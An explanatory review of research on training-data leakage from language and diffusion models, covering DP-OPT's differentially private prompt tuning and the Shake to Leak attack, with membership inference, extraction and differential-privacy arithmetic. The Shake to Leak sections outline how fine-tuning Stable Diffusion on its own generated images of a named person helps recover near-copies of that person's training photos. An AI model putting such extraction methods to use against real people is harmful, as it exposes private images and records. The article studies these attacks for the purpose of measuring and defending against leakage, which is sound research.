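# Zhangyang Wang's group on the privacy risks of language models and diffusion models

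## What a generative model can reveal, and how leakage is measured

A generative model is a neural network that produces text, pictures or other material resembling its training data. A language model learns from text by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one), and an image generator learns from pictures with captions. Much of this material comes from the open web, and some of it was never meant to be there. For example, LAION, a large public image collection, contains medical photographs of patients. Training data leakage occurs when a model, or something made from private data such as a prompt, reveals information about the records used to make it. The leak can be a near-perfect copy of a photograph, but more often it is a statistical hint that a particular record was in the training data.

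Zhangyang (Atlas) Wang's group at the University of Texas at Austin wrote two main papers on the subject with Junyuan Hong and Bo Li. In *DP-OPT*, released in December 2023 and presented at the ICLR conference in 2024, Hong, Wang and colleagues considered how a hospital or company could tune a prompt on its private records and use it on a commercial model without showing the records to the model's provider. In *Shake to Leak* (March 2024), Zhangheng Li, Hong and colleagues described an attack, asking whether further training can make an image generator reveal more of the pictures it originally learned from.

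### Adapting a model, and whose data is at risk

Developers first train a model on a huge general dataset, which is called pre-training. Other people then adapt the model to their own purposes, and the cheapest way is to change its input. A prompt is the text that accompanies the user's input, such as an instruction to classify a film review as positive or negative. An instruction in ordinary words is a discrete prompt, and any language model can take it. A soft prompt is a learned string of numbers placed before the input, and it normally works only on the model it was trained for. In-context learning puts worked examples in the prompt, such as five reviews with their correct labels followed by a sixth without one, and the model continues the pattern. This leaves the model unchanged, but whoever runs it receives the examples.

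Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller dataset and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a version that takes less computation. It leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices whose product it adds to them. For a weight matrix of 1,000 by 1,000, full fine-tuning adjusts a million numbers. LoRA at rank 8 trains one matrix of 1,000 by 8 and another of 8 by 1,000, for a total of 16,000 numbers.

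Three sets of data are at risk, and they often belong to different people. The first is the model's original training data, which anyone who can query or download the pre-trained model can try to extract. The second is the data used to adapt the model, which may leak through the fine-tuned model or the tuned prompt. *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models* (2024) examines a common case, in which people fine-tune a public image generator on their own pictures and upload the result. An attacker can then download both the original and fine-tuned models and try to reconstruct the pictures. The third set is the queries that users send, which the model's operator receives.

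Shake to Leak studies leakage of a model's original training data. DP-OPT protects the data used to adapt a model, but the resulting prompt runs on a cloud model, so a hospital that follows the method correctly still sends the provider every patient note it wants classified.

### How a diffusion model makes a picture

Image generators such as Stable Diffusion are diffusion models, which *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) describes as nothing more than image denoisers. During training, a program adds random amounts of noise to clean pictures and adjusts the network until it predicts that noise well. To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise and uses the network to remove a little at each of many steps, while a numerical encoding of the caption guides the result.

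None of this requires the network to store a copy of any picture. But it tends to denoise its training pictures somewhat more accurately than others, because it was trained to denoise them. Nasr and colleagues found this gap easiest to see at moderate noise. Every picture is easy to restore when there is too little noise and hard to restore when there is too much.

### Membership inference

A membership inference attack guesses whether a given record was in a model's training data. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, define it as a game. A challenger trains a model, then flips a coin to decide whether to give the attacker a training record or a fresh record from the same source. The attacker can query the model and must guess which kind of record it was given. In practice, an attack computes a score for the record and guesses "member"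 if the score is above some threshold. The simplest score comes from the model's loss, its error on the record, since models usually have lower error on data they were trained on.

Suppose an attack scores eight photographs and flags those above a threshold as training data. The four photographs from the training set (members) score 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, and the four non-members score 0.8, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. With the threshold at 0.65, the attack finds two of the four members (a true-positive rate of 50%) and wrongly flags one of the four non-members (a false-positive rate of 25%). At 0.85, it flags no non-members but finds only one member.

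AUC summarizes an attack's performance across all thresholds. *Membership Inference Attacks against Large Audio Language Models* (2026) defines it as the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. Here the member scores higher in 11 of the 16 pairings, so the AUC is 0.69, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect.

An average like that can badly misrepresent the danger. Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical attacks with the same average accuracy. Attack A identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else, while Attack B is right 50.05% of the time about any user. Attack B is useless, but Attack A fully exposes one user in a thousand even though its AUC is barely above 0.5.

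A real test showed the opposite mismatch. Against an image classifier, the simple loss attack was correct 60% of the time. But among the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss, which the attack rates as most likely to be members, it was correct only 48% of the time, and at a false-positive rate of 0.1% it found no members. It was good at recognizing pictures that were *not* in the training set.

So researchers also report the true-positive rate at 1% false positives, which is the share of real training records an attack identifies when it wrongly flags only 1% of the others. This matters more to a person who might be exposed, because being flagged is good evidence only if false positives are rare. Say a clinic trains a model on 1,000 patients from a town of 100,000. An attack with a true-positive rate of 20% at 1% false positives flags 200 patients and 990 other people. Being flagged raises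 the chance that someone is a patient from 1% to about 17%, which is a real loss of privacy but far from proof. Carlini and colleagues therefore prefer stricter limits, 0.1% or lower, and *LeakBoost* (2026) treats AUC as supplementary. In Shake to Leak, membership inference improves mostly in AUC and hardly at all in the true-positive rate at 1% false positives.

A high score can also be an artifact if members and non-members come from different sources, because the attack may only be telling the sources apart. For the speech dataset LibriSpeech, *Membership Inference Attacks against Large Audio Language Models* reports an AUC of 0.938, but a test based on the acoustics alone, without using the model, reached 0.998.

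In cleaner comparisons, attacks on language models look weak. *CheckMIABench* (2026) tested several on Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and none had an AUC significantly above 0.5. One attack found 2.5 times as many members as chance at a false positive rate of 1%, but only on the smallest model.

Those attacks may have done poorly because they used too little compute. A stronger attack, LiRA, trains many models, some with the target record and some without, and checks which group's losses on that record are closer to the target model's. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained over 4,000 models of up to a billion parameters to run LiRA properly. It beat chance, but under typical training conditions the AUC stayed below 0.7. Training for ten passes over the data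 raised the AUC to about 0.8 for one model. Small image generators are much more vulnerable. Nasr and colleagues attacked diffusion models trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny pictures, and identified over 70% of members at a 1% false positive rate.

### Data extraction

Membership inference needs a record to test. Data extraction means getting a model to output a copy or near-copy of a training record, which the attacker need not already have. For text, researchers usually look for word-for-word matches. Pictures need some tolerance, so Nasr and colleagues compute a distance between images *a* and *b* with *d* pixel values each,

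$$\ell_2(a,b)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (a_i-b_i)^2},$$

and in their main test on Stable Diffusion they counted an image as extracted when it lay within 0.15 of a training picture. This is a narrow criterion. A new, perfectly recognizable portrait of Barack Obama does not count.

They took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated training images and generated 500 pictures from each, 175 million in all. Two runs on the same caption normally give different pictures, so they suspected memorization when ten or more of the 500 were nearly identical. The distance rule confirmed 94 extracted images, and manual inspection brought the total to 109. Most showed a recognizable person. Duplication was a major cause, though the search covered only heavily duplicated images. Duplication is not required, since Imagen, a larger generator, reproduced three of 500 unusual pictures that each appeared only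 once in its training data.

Extracting training data would be harder for an outsider than it was for the researchers. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that earlier extraction methods rely on extra help, such as known captions or access to the training set.

Success at membership inference does not imply that extraction will work. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked as most likely to be in one model's training data, 713 of which were. They estimated how many attempts an attacker would need to extract the next 50 tokens of each text from its first 50. Even for the easiest member, a 90% chance of success would take about 230,000 attempts. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, found that most of the 14 models they examined had not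 memorized most of 200 books, but that another model, Llama 3.1 70B, could be made to produce nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from its first few words.

### Differential privacy

A successful attack proves that a model leaks. A failed one proves little, since somebody may build a better attack next year. Differential privacy (DP) instead sets a mathematical limit that holds against any attack. Hong and colleagues use the standard definition, which concerns a randomized procedure *M* that turns a dataset into an output; in DP-OPT the output is a prompt. For every two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ by one added or removed record, and every set *E* of possible outputs,

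$$\Pr[M(D)\in E]\;\le\; e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in E]+\delta .$$

The privacy budget consists of epsilon, which sets how strict the limit is (smaller is stricter), and delta, a small allowance for the limit failing. Delta deserves more suspicion than it usually gets, because a procedure that published each record in full with probability delta, and did nothing else, would satisfy the definition even with epsilon at zero. DP-OPT sets delta to one divided by the number of training records, and at that value such a procedure would publish one record on average. DP-OPT works quite differently, but its epsilon and delta alone would not rule out such a leak.

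Now ignore delta and put in some numbers. An observer thinks it 50% likely that a record was in the dataset, which is odds of 1 to 1. Seeing the output can multiply those odds by at most e^epsilon. At epsilon 1 they rise to at most 2.72 to 1, or 73%. At epsilon 8 the limit is 2,981 to 1, or 99.97%. For an observer who starts at probability λ, *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) gives the ceiling as

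$$\sigma\!\left(\epsilon+\log\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\right),$$

where σ is the logistic function, which turns log-odds back into a probability. Someone who starts at 1% can reach 2.7% at epsilon 1 and 96.8% at epsilon 8. The starting point matters when reading such figures, and *Bounds on the Posterior-to-Prior Ratios for Inclusion Belief under Bounded Differential Privacy* (2026) argues that a data holder learns more from the change in belief than from where the belief ends up.

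The definition also limits the attack scores described earlier. For a given record, the true-positive rate can be at most e^epsilon times the false-positive rate. With epsilon at 1 and a false-positive rate of 1%, an attack's true-positive rate can therefore reach at most 2.7%. With epsilon at 8, this limit is far above 100%, and the guarantee still allows an almost perfect attack. Pathiraja and Reiter (2026), in *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds*, note that the literature recommends an epsilon below 1 but practitioners use larger values. Hong and colleagues use 8, citing common practice.

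The 99.97% figure for an epsilon-8 prompt is an upper bound on how sure someone who sees the prompt can become. For this bound, *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (2025) assumes an adversary who knows every other record in full and the target's attributes, and lacks only the knowledge of whether the target was included. Real attackers usually know much less.

Measured leakage can therefore be far below the maximum that DP allows. *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (Bertoli, 2026) tested attacks on models that predict soybean seed color from genes. Without DP, a version of LiRA found 12 of 13 members at a 1% false positive rate. At epsilon 200, where the formal guarantee is practically meaningless, it found none, though an attack that combined several signals still found four. At epsilon 10, neither attack found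 any. Thirteen members is a tiny sample, and DP greatly reduced accuracy in simulations, from around 93% without it to between 16% and 47% at epsilon 10. When epsilon is large, low leakage has to be confirmed by testing because the formal guarantee does not ensure it.

Even a small epsilon has limits. The definition protects one record at a time, so at epsilon 1, a person with five records in a dataset has only the protection of epsilon 5. In 2025, NIST, the US standards agency, finalized guidelines for evaluating DP guarantees. They give the example of a vendor who promises that re-identification will be impossible, which DP does not guarantee. DP limits what an output reveals *because* a person's record was included, but the output can still reveal general facts. If a hospital's data show that a certain drug causes a rash, an observer can guess that a patient on the drug has one, whether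 or not that patient's record was in the data.

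## Tuning a prompt on private records for use with a cloud model

Suppose a hospital has several thousand labelled patient notes and wants a commercial model to sort new ones. The usual way to tune a prompt is to try many versions on the labelled notes and keep the best, but with a cloud model every trial sends notes to the provider. Hong and colleagues set three requirements for a safer method. The records must stay on the hospital's own machines. The finished prompt, which the provider will see, must not reveal what the records contain. And the provider must not have to share its model's weights, which are a trade secret. They assume an attacker who works for the provider and sees only the prompt, but can use any language model to analyze it.

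Hong and colleagues propose tuning the prompt on a small local model and sending only the tuned prompt to the cloud. This works only if a prompt tuned on one model also suits another. Prompts from PEZ, a method that converts a soft prompt into the nearest real tokens, tend to be gibberish and usually lose accuracy on a new model. Fluent instructions written by a language model do better. Hong's team first tried DLN-1 (from "Deep Language Network"), an earlier method that produces such instructions, with Vicuna-7b, an open model with 7 billion parameters. On four classification tasks, the prompts scored about 8 points higher on OpenAI's DaVinci-003 than on Vicuna-7b itself, at least partly because DaVinci-003 is the stronger model.

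DLN-1 has the model label some training records using the current instruction. It then shows the model its correct and incorrect answers, prompts it to write an improved instruction, samples several, and keeps the one that best predicts the training labels. This can leak private records, because they are in the model's input when it writes the instruction, and language models readily repeat their input. One prompt for SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, included "Buy the movie milk when the TV cow is free" and two other phrases from the training set, with only the capitals changed.

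The model still copied records when Hong and colleagues told it to give no examples. Telling it to invent examples stopped the copying, but a membership inference attack on the prompt still reached an AUC of 0.69.

### Writing a prompt by noisy vote

DP-OPT keeps DLN-1's basic approach but builds the prompt one token at a time, from many small groups of records:

1. The local model labels the training records using a starting instruction, which shows where it succeeds and fails.
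2. The program draws a random batch of records and splits it into groups that have no records in common.
3. For each group separately, the local model reads the group's records and the prompt so far, and predicts the next token. Each prediction counts as one vote.
4. The program adds noise to the vote counts and appends the winner to the prompt. It then draws a new batch for the next token.
5. After producing several prompts this way, the program tests them on private records it had set aside and picks one at random, strongly favoring those with more correct answers.

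Since the groups do not overlap, one record can affect only one group's vote. If an actor's name appears in a single review, only one group is likely to predict it.

Noise also causes a problem because Vicuna's vocabulary has around 30,000 tokens. The standard noisy vote picks each token with probability proportional to exp(ε₀ × votes / 2), where ε₀ is the epsilon used to choose that token. Each token with no votes has a tiny chance of being picked, but across some 30,000 tokens those chances add up. At an ε₀ of 0.8, which DP-OPT uses on two of its tasks, a token with 20 votes would be picked less than one time in ten if all the others had none.

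DP-OPT therefore uses LimitedDomain, an algorithm that Durfee and Rogers (2019), in *Practical Differentially Private Top-k Selection with Pay-what-you-get Composition*, designed at LinkedIn for finding the most popular items without listing every possible one. Only the ten tokens with the most votes can win. They compete against a "no answer" option, whose score before noise is

$$h_\perp = h_{(11)} + 1 + \frac{2}{\epsilon_0}\ln\frac{1}{\delta_0},$$

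where $h_{(11)}$ is the number of votes for the eleventh-ranked token and $\delta_0$ is the delta spent on each token. If "no answer" wins, the program tries again with a new batch, and a second failure in a row ends the prompt.

The threshold is needed because the list of ten can itself reveal private information. Suppose a token is on the list only because of one record, and has one more vote than the eleventh-ranked token. It then trails "no answer" by (2/ε₀) ln(1/δ₀) votes. Each vote of difference changes the odds by a factor of exp(ε₀/2), so the token's odds of beating "no answer" are exactly δ₀ to 1.

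For SST-2, the batch has 205 groups of five records, or about 1.5% of the 66,674 training records. With ε₀ at 1.8 and δ₀ at 5 × 10⁻⁷, "no answer" scores 17.1 votes more than the eleventh-ranked token. (The margin is nearly 18 if one record can change two counts, as happens when a group switches its vote.) A token that leads the eleventh by 17 votes therefore beats "no answer" only about half the time, while one that leads by 22 beats it about 99% of the time.

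Suppose 90 groups predict "movie", 87 predict "film", and the eleventh-ranked token has 2 votes. "No answer" then scores about 19 and has almost no chance of being chosen. "Movie" beats "film" with odds of about 15 to 1. A surname predicted by only one group is not on the list.

Smaller datasets make this harder. Trec, a dataset of questions sorted into six types, has only 5,452 training records. Its settings are 102 groups of three, ε₀ = 0.8 and δ₀ = 4 × 10⁻⁶. The required lead is about 32 votes, so a token needs votes from at least nearly a third of the groups to have an even chance against "no answer".

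### Why the budget limits the prompt's length

Every token uses up some of the privacy budget. If the costs simply added up, five tokens at 1.8 each would already exceed the total of 8. Random batches stretch the budget, since a record outside the batch cannot affect the vote. The total also grows more slowly than the sum. Hong and colleagues show that for *m* tokens it is of the order of

$$\epsilon = O\!\left(\epsilon_0\sqrt{m\log(1/\delta')}\right),$$

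with a total delta of $m\delta_0+\delta'$, where $\delta'$ is a small extra allowance. By this rule, a prompt four times as long costs about twice the epsilon. The program uses a tighter numerical calculation, but prompts still stop at 50 tokens. The final choice among prompts adds nothing to this cost because it uses separate records.

With a small privacy budget, DP-OPT generates almost no new text. At a total epsilon of 1 on SST-2, LimitedDomain blocked all new text, and accuracy on Vicuna-7b dropped to about 86%. Larger models lost much less accuracy because they can already do the task from the starting instruction, so the private records had little to add.

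### Results on four tasks

In the main experiment, Vicuna-7b wrote the prompts and DaVinci-003 used them. Besides SST-2 and Trec, the tasks were Mpqa (judging whether short texts are positive or negative) and Disaster (deciding whether a sentence concerns a disaster). The total epsilon was 8, which gives only a loose privacy guarantee. The figures are accuracies averaged over three random seeds.

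| Method | SST-2 | Trec | Mpqa | Disaster | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned starting instruction | 92.4% | 51.8% | 84.5% | 76.4% | 76.3% |
| DP-OPT | 92.2% | 68.7% | 85.8% | 78.9% | 81.4% |
| OPT (the same vote without noise) | 92.4% | 71.5% | 85.8% | 79.0% | 82.2% |
| Five private examples in the prompt | 94.7% | 79.1% | 88.8% | 69.0% | 82.9% |

DP-OPT comes within 1.5 points of putting private examples straight into the prompt, which is impressive for a method that hides them. But about four fifths of its gain over the untuned instruction comes from Trec. The average gain on the other three tasks is 1.2 points, with no gain on SST-2. The Trec result also varies widely across the three seeds, at 72.2%, 61.2% and 72.4%.

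One of the three tuned prompts for SST-2 was the unchanged starting instruction. Another added only "# Student successes Input:", a fragment of the template used to ask for improvements. All three Disaster prompts ended in much the same fragment, and they beat the untuned instruction by 2.5 points. Hong and colleagues guess that the word "successes" encourages successful answers. The fragment contains nothing from the private records, so the Disaster gain is poor evidence that DP-OPT learned from them.

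Some transfers failed badly. The Disaster prompts scored 65.6% on Vicuna-7b but 42.9% on Llama-2-70b, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing between the task's two answers. Results from the three seeds were within a fraction of a point of each other, so a single bad run doesn't explain the drop. The Mpqa prompts fell from 80.7% to 67.8% when moved to Vicuna-33b but rose to 82.8% on Llama-2-13b. A hospital would struggle to catch such a failure in advance, because testing the prompt on the cloud model means sending it patient notes.

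Later work on prompt tuning that doesn't involve privacy also finds that prompts transfer unevenly between models. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) reports that 31 of 49 transfers between models raised accuracy on chess puzzles and 16 lowered it. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), a prompt tuned for one model lowered another's accuracy on a test of logical inference by 1.4% on average.

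Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) got better results in *Optimize Cheap, Deploy Strong*. They scored candidate prompts on a cheap model and used the winner on a stronger one. In 36 of 48 cases, it matched or beat a prompt tuned directly on the stronger model. But this depended on having a strong model write the prompts. On one instruction-following test, with the same cheap model scoring the prompts, accuracy was 54.6% with a strong writer and 39.5% with a weaker one. DP-OPT cannot use a strong cloud model to write prompts, because the writer reads private records. A data holder could run a better open model than Vicuna-7b, which dates from 2023, but a better local model leaves less reason to use the cloud.

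To measure leakage, Hong and colleagues ran a version of the LiRA membership inference attack on the prompts. Against DLN-1, it reached an AUC of 0.77 on both SST-2 and Mpqa. Against DP-OPT, the AUC was between 0.46 and 0.52 on all four tasks, which is about chance, but it was also between 0.44 and 0.51 against OPT, which has no noise. The vote alone seems enough to defeat this attack, so the test cannot measure what the noise adds, and the case for the noise rests on the mathematical guarantee.

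### Tuning an open model instead

DP-OPT needs a capable local model to write the prompt. In *Open LLMs are Necessary for Current Private Adaptations*, Hanke, Blanchard and colleagues (2024) argue for adapting the local model itself and not using a cloud model. Their preferred method is private LoRA, which limits each record's influence on the added matrices during training and mixes in noise. On the same four tasks, also at epsilon 8, private LoRA averaged 90.3% on Vicuna-7b and 89.3% on RoBERTa Large, which has 355 million parameters. DP-OPT's prompts averaged 81.4% on DaVinci-003 and 75.3% on Vicuna-7b.

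That large gap again comes mostly from Trec, where private LoRA on Vicuna-7b scored 97.3% against DP-OPT's 68.7%. On each of the other tasks the difference is between 2 and 3 points. For training plus 10,000 queries, Hanke and colleagues estimate a cost of $8.10 for DP-OPT, $14.58 for private LoRA on Vicuna-7b and $3.85 for private LoRA on RoBERTa Large. Queries are much cheaper on the local models, so by these figures Vicuna-7b becomes cheaper overall than DP-OPT after about 22,000 queries.

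Their most serious objection is that the provider still reads every new note the hospital wants sorted. DP-OPT protects only the old notes, even though the new ones may be just as sensitive. With a local model, the provider sees neither. Hanke and colleagues grant that DP-OPT protects training records better than the three other methods for closed models they examined. Those methods generally send private records to the provider as examples, though a variant of one avoids this by using a local model.

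Several groups are working on hiding queries. *SharedRequest* (2026) describes methods that replace sensitive words with random alternatives before a query leaves the user's machine, and notes that these methods do not balance privacy and usefulness well. *Differentially Private and Communication Efficient Large Language Model Split Inference* (2026) presents a method that adds noise to the user's input and uses a soft prompt to recover some of the lost quality.

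An experiment by Hong and colleagues suggests that adding noise to the text of training records can make the resulting prompts much worse. They ran DLN-1 on records altered this way, and on Trec the resulting prompts scored 31.1% on Vicuna-7b, against 65.3% for DP-OPT. The comparison is only rough because the two methods define epsilon differently.

DP-OPT makes more sense when the training records are secret but the queries are not, and when the task is too hard for any model the data holder can run. For example, a hospital might tune a prompt on its own notes and use it to sort published case reports. The four tasks here test this poorly, because a model with 355 million parameters can learn them. School mathematics is a better test. On the GSM8K word problems, *DP-ES* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reached 88.1% with DeepSeek-V3.2 through its cloud service but only 53.8% with Qwen2.5-7B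 on a local machine, using the same private tuning method for both.

### Newer ways to tune a private prompt

The DP-ES method works with whole prompts instead of single tokens. A language model rewrites existing prompts without seeing any private records. The program then tests each version on ten private records, adds noise to its score, and keeps the best two for the next round. Only the scoring uses up the privacy budget, which stays below an epsilon of 1.

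Liu and colleagues compared DP-ES with DP-OPT at a total epsilon of 1. Over 30 runs on GSM8K, DP-OPT averaged 49.5% with a standard deviation of 28.5 points, while the standard deviation for DP-ES was 3.2 points. They attribute this variation to DP-OPT's token-by-token method, which cannot undo a bad choice. On BANKING77 (sorting bank customers' questions) and Alpaca (following general instructions), the two methods were within two points of each other. These tests used a version of DP-OPT adapted for cloud models, so the original may be less unstable.

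The main DP-ES runs drop DP-OPT's first requirement, that the records stay local. They score prompts by sending the records to DeepSeek's service. Liu and colleagues state that they treat this service as trusted and that their guarantee does not hide the records from it. The test data are public, but a hospital could do the same with patient notes only if it trusted the provider. The runs on Qwen2.5-7B do keep the records local. In those runs, DP-ES scored 53.8% on GSM8K and DP-OPT scored 37.4%, while DP-OPT was slightly ahead on medical exam questions, 83.0% to 81.2%. Liu and colleagues did not move the locally tuned prompts to a cloud model, which is the purpose of DP-OPT.

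DP-ES also may not learn much from the private records. Each score is an accuracy between 0 and 1, and the added noise has a standard deviation of 1. If one prompt is right 90% of the time and another 50%, the better one gets the higher noisy score only about 61% of the time. The good results probably come more from the language model's ability to write sensible prompts unaided. A score for the untuned starting prompt would help settle this.

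*Efficient and Privacy-Preserving Soft Prompt Transfer for LLMs* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different method, POST, which needs the provider's help. The provider trains a much smaller model to imitate its large one and gives it to the user. The user tunes a soft prompt on the small model locally, with differential privacy if desired, and sends back the prompt. The provider then uses public data to adjust the prompt until it changes the large model's behavior much as it changed the small one's. The large model's weights stay secret, but the provider still sees the queries, a privacy risk that Wang and colleagues place outside the scope of their work.

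In their direct comparison at epsilon 8, with Llama2-7b as the large model, POST scored 89.9% on SST-2 and 80.2% on Mpqa, while DP-OPT scored 72.6% and 61.8%. But DP-OPT's prompts came from GPT-2, which is far weaker at writing them than Vicuna-7b. Using Vicuna-7b, Hong and colleagues had reported 92.7% and 82.8% on the somewhat larger Llama-2-13b. POST's figures also use whichever public dataset worked best, and another choice gave only 68.9% on Mpqa. The comparison still shows that DP-OPT suits a data holder who can run a good local model, and that POST may suit one who cannot, if the cloud model's provider cooperates.

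## Checking whether fine-tuning makes an image model leak more

A publisher can test an image generator for leakage before releasing it. But people will then fine-tune the model, on their own machines or through the publisher's fine-tuning service, and the resulting models may leak more or less than the original.

In *Shake to Leak*, Li and colleagues fine-tuned an image generator on pictures it had generated itself, and their attacks then recovered more of its original training pictures. This contradicts the usual expectation that a fine-tuned model will leak less because fine-tuning makes it forget. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, describe how a language model drifts away from its pre-training data as it trains on new text, and found that mixing in as little as 1% of the original data prevents this.

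### The procedure and the proposed explanation

The auditor first has the model generate many pictures of one subject, from a prompt such as "a photo of [person's name]". The auditor then fine-tunes the model on those pictures with a standard method and runs the same membership inference and extraction tests on the original and fine-tuned models. An attacker needs only the person's name and a way to fine-tune the model. A publisher also has the training set, so it can check suspected copies against the original images.

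Li and colleagues attribute the effect to overfitting. A model trained on billions of pictures has not fitted any one person's pictures as closely as it could. Fine-tuning on one person makes the model fit that person's pictures more closely, so its error also falls on their real training pictures. The generated pictures have visible flaws and differ too much from the closest training pictures to count as extracted copies.

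Training a model on its own output can make it leak more because the information it holds about the original training pictures becomes easier to extract. The fine-tuning cannot add to that information, since the original model was its only source.

### Results for 40 celebrities

Li and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion v1-1, which was trained on 2.17 billion LAION pictures. They chose the 40 celebrities with the most pictures in CelebA, a public photo collection, as stand-ins for private people. The membership test used 50,000 pictures, 1,250 for each celebrity, split evenly between members and non-members.

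Their test was SecMI, from *Are Diffusion Models Vulnerable to Membership Inference Attacks?* (2023). It adds noise to a picture and measures how accurately the model reconstructs it at a fixed step. A small error suggests that the picture was in the training set. For extraction, Li and colleagues generated 5,000 pictures of each person, used SecMI to pick out likely copies, and compared these with the training set.

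They tried several ways of fine-tuning:

| Method | What it trains | AUC | True-positive rate at 1% false positives | Extracted pictures per person | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | Nothing | 0.712 | 16.7% | Under 0.5 | – |
| End-to-end | Every weight | 0.722 | 16.7% | 0 | – |
| Hypernetwork | Small added networks that change how the prompt guides the picture | 0.734 | 16.8% | 4.3 | 80.2% |
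| Textual Inversion | Only the numbers that represent the prompt's words | 0.738 | 16.9% | 14.2 | 87.5% |
| LoRA | Small matrices added to the weights | 0.745 | 16.9% | 13.1 | 86.8% |
| DreamBooth | The prompt's words, the text encoder and the denoising network | 0.758 | 17.2% | 12.5 | 85.7% |
| DreamBooth with LoRA | The same parts as DreamBooth, through small added matrices | 0.766 | 17.5% | 15.8 | 88.7% |

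The gain in the true-positive rate is tiny. At best, the attack identified about five more of each person's 625 training pictures in the test. Extraction increased much more, from almost nothing to 15.8 pictures per person (16.3 in another version of the abstract). Of the pictures that SecMI picked out, 88.7% were real near-copies.

Li and colleagues say in one place that the training set has 50,000 to 200,000 pictures of each person. Elsewhere they give percentages that work out to about 110,000 to 330,000. By either count, the attack still recovered fewer than one in 3,000 of each person's pictures.

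Training every weight worked worst, apparently because it included the image encoder and decoder, which convert pictures to and from the compressed form the model works on. Fine-tuning only those two parts lowered the AUC to 0.681.

Textual Inversion is the most informative case. It changes about 9,200 numbers and leaves the denoising network exactly as published, yet it led to 14.2 extracted pictures per person. The published network could therefore already produce these near-copies when given the right input. The network can't have overfitted during fine-tuning, although the representation of the prompt may have.

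### Testing the explanation with other pictures

If fitting the subject more closely causes the leak, the choice of fine-tuning pictures should matter. Li and colleagues compared four sets, using DreamBooth with LoRA each time:

| Fine-tuning pictures | AUC | True-positive rate at 1% false positives | Extracted pictures per person | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated pictures | 0.698 | 17.5% | 0 | – |
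| Real pictures of the person, not in the training set | 0.705 | 16.7% | 12.1 | 49.3% |
| The model's own pictures of the person | 0.766 | 17.5% | 15.8 | 88.7% |
| The person's true training pictures | 0.783 | 17.9% | 20.6 | 93.1% |

The extraction results support the explanation fairly well. Fine-tuning on unrelated pictures produced no near-copies, while fine-tuning on any of the three sets showing the right person did. With real but unseen photographs, about half of the suspected copies were false. Li and colleagues think that training on non-members made it harder for SecMI to distinguish them from members.

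The membership results are less convincing. Unrelated pictures gave the same true-positive rate as the model's own pictures, so the small rise in that rate doesn't support the explanation. Li and colleagues also report the original model's rate as 16.7% in one place and 16.9% in another, a difference equal to a quarter of the best gain.

Fine-tuning on the true training pictures gives a rough upper limit on what this kind of fine-tuning could achieve. Li and colleagues write that fine-tuning on the model's own pictures achieved 90% of that improvement in AUC. But they seem to have used the limit from a much smaller model, 0.772. With the Stable Diffusion limit of 0.783, the AUC rose by 0.054 out of a possible 0.071, or about 76%.

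Two further experiments changed how much the attacker knew. Adding random noise to the weights of a very small model raised its AUC from 0.713 to 0.786, though the higher figure is the average of the best three of 10,000 tries. Adding noise to Stable Diffusion only lowered its AUC. When the attacker also used pictures of other subjects to teach the model a prompt word meaning "in the training set", the number of pictures extracted per person rose to 44.8.

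### Whether the membership test measures membership

The member images came from LAION, while the non-members came from CelebA and, when CelebA had too few, from the web. SecMI's results may therefore partly reflect differences between the collections rather than membership.

In *Real-World Benchmarks Make Membership Inference Attacks Fail on Diffusion Models*, Liang and You (2024) measured how much SecMI's results on Stable Diffusion v1.5 depend on whether members and non-members come from the same dataset. With members from LAION and non-members from COCO, another public image collection, SecMI had an AUC of 0.699 and a true-positive rate of 29% at 1% false positives. With both groups from LAION, the AUC fell to 0.523 and the true-positive rate to 1.3%, barely above chance. A classifier that never used the image generator did better than SecMI on the LAION and COCO data, finding 90% of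 members at a false-positive rate of 12%.

Li and colleagues' starting AUC of 0.712 is close to the mismatched score, so differences between the collections probably explain much of it. Some of it could reflect real memorization, since famous photographs often appear many times in web data and models memorize duplicates more easily.

Comparing the model before and after fine-tuning helps, because a fixed difference between the collections affects both scores. But fine-tuning may widen that difference. The model's own pictures resemble LAION's, so training on them could lower its error on LAION-style portraits, including ones it never saw, more than on CelebA photographs. The AUC would then rise even if the model revealed nothing more about membership. The AUC fell slightly for real but unseen photographs, which is compatible with this explanation because those photographs, like some non-members,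 came from the web.

A publisher can avoid the problem by setting aside a random sample of pictures before pre-training and using them as non-members. Liang and You had such a split for Kohaku-XL, a model fine-tuned on 5.2 million comic images, and SecMI's AUC on that split was 0.501. *Noise Aggregation Analysis Driven by Small-Noise Injection* (2025) still uses mismatched collections, taking members from LAION and non-members from COCO.

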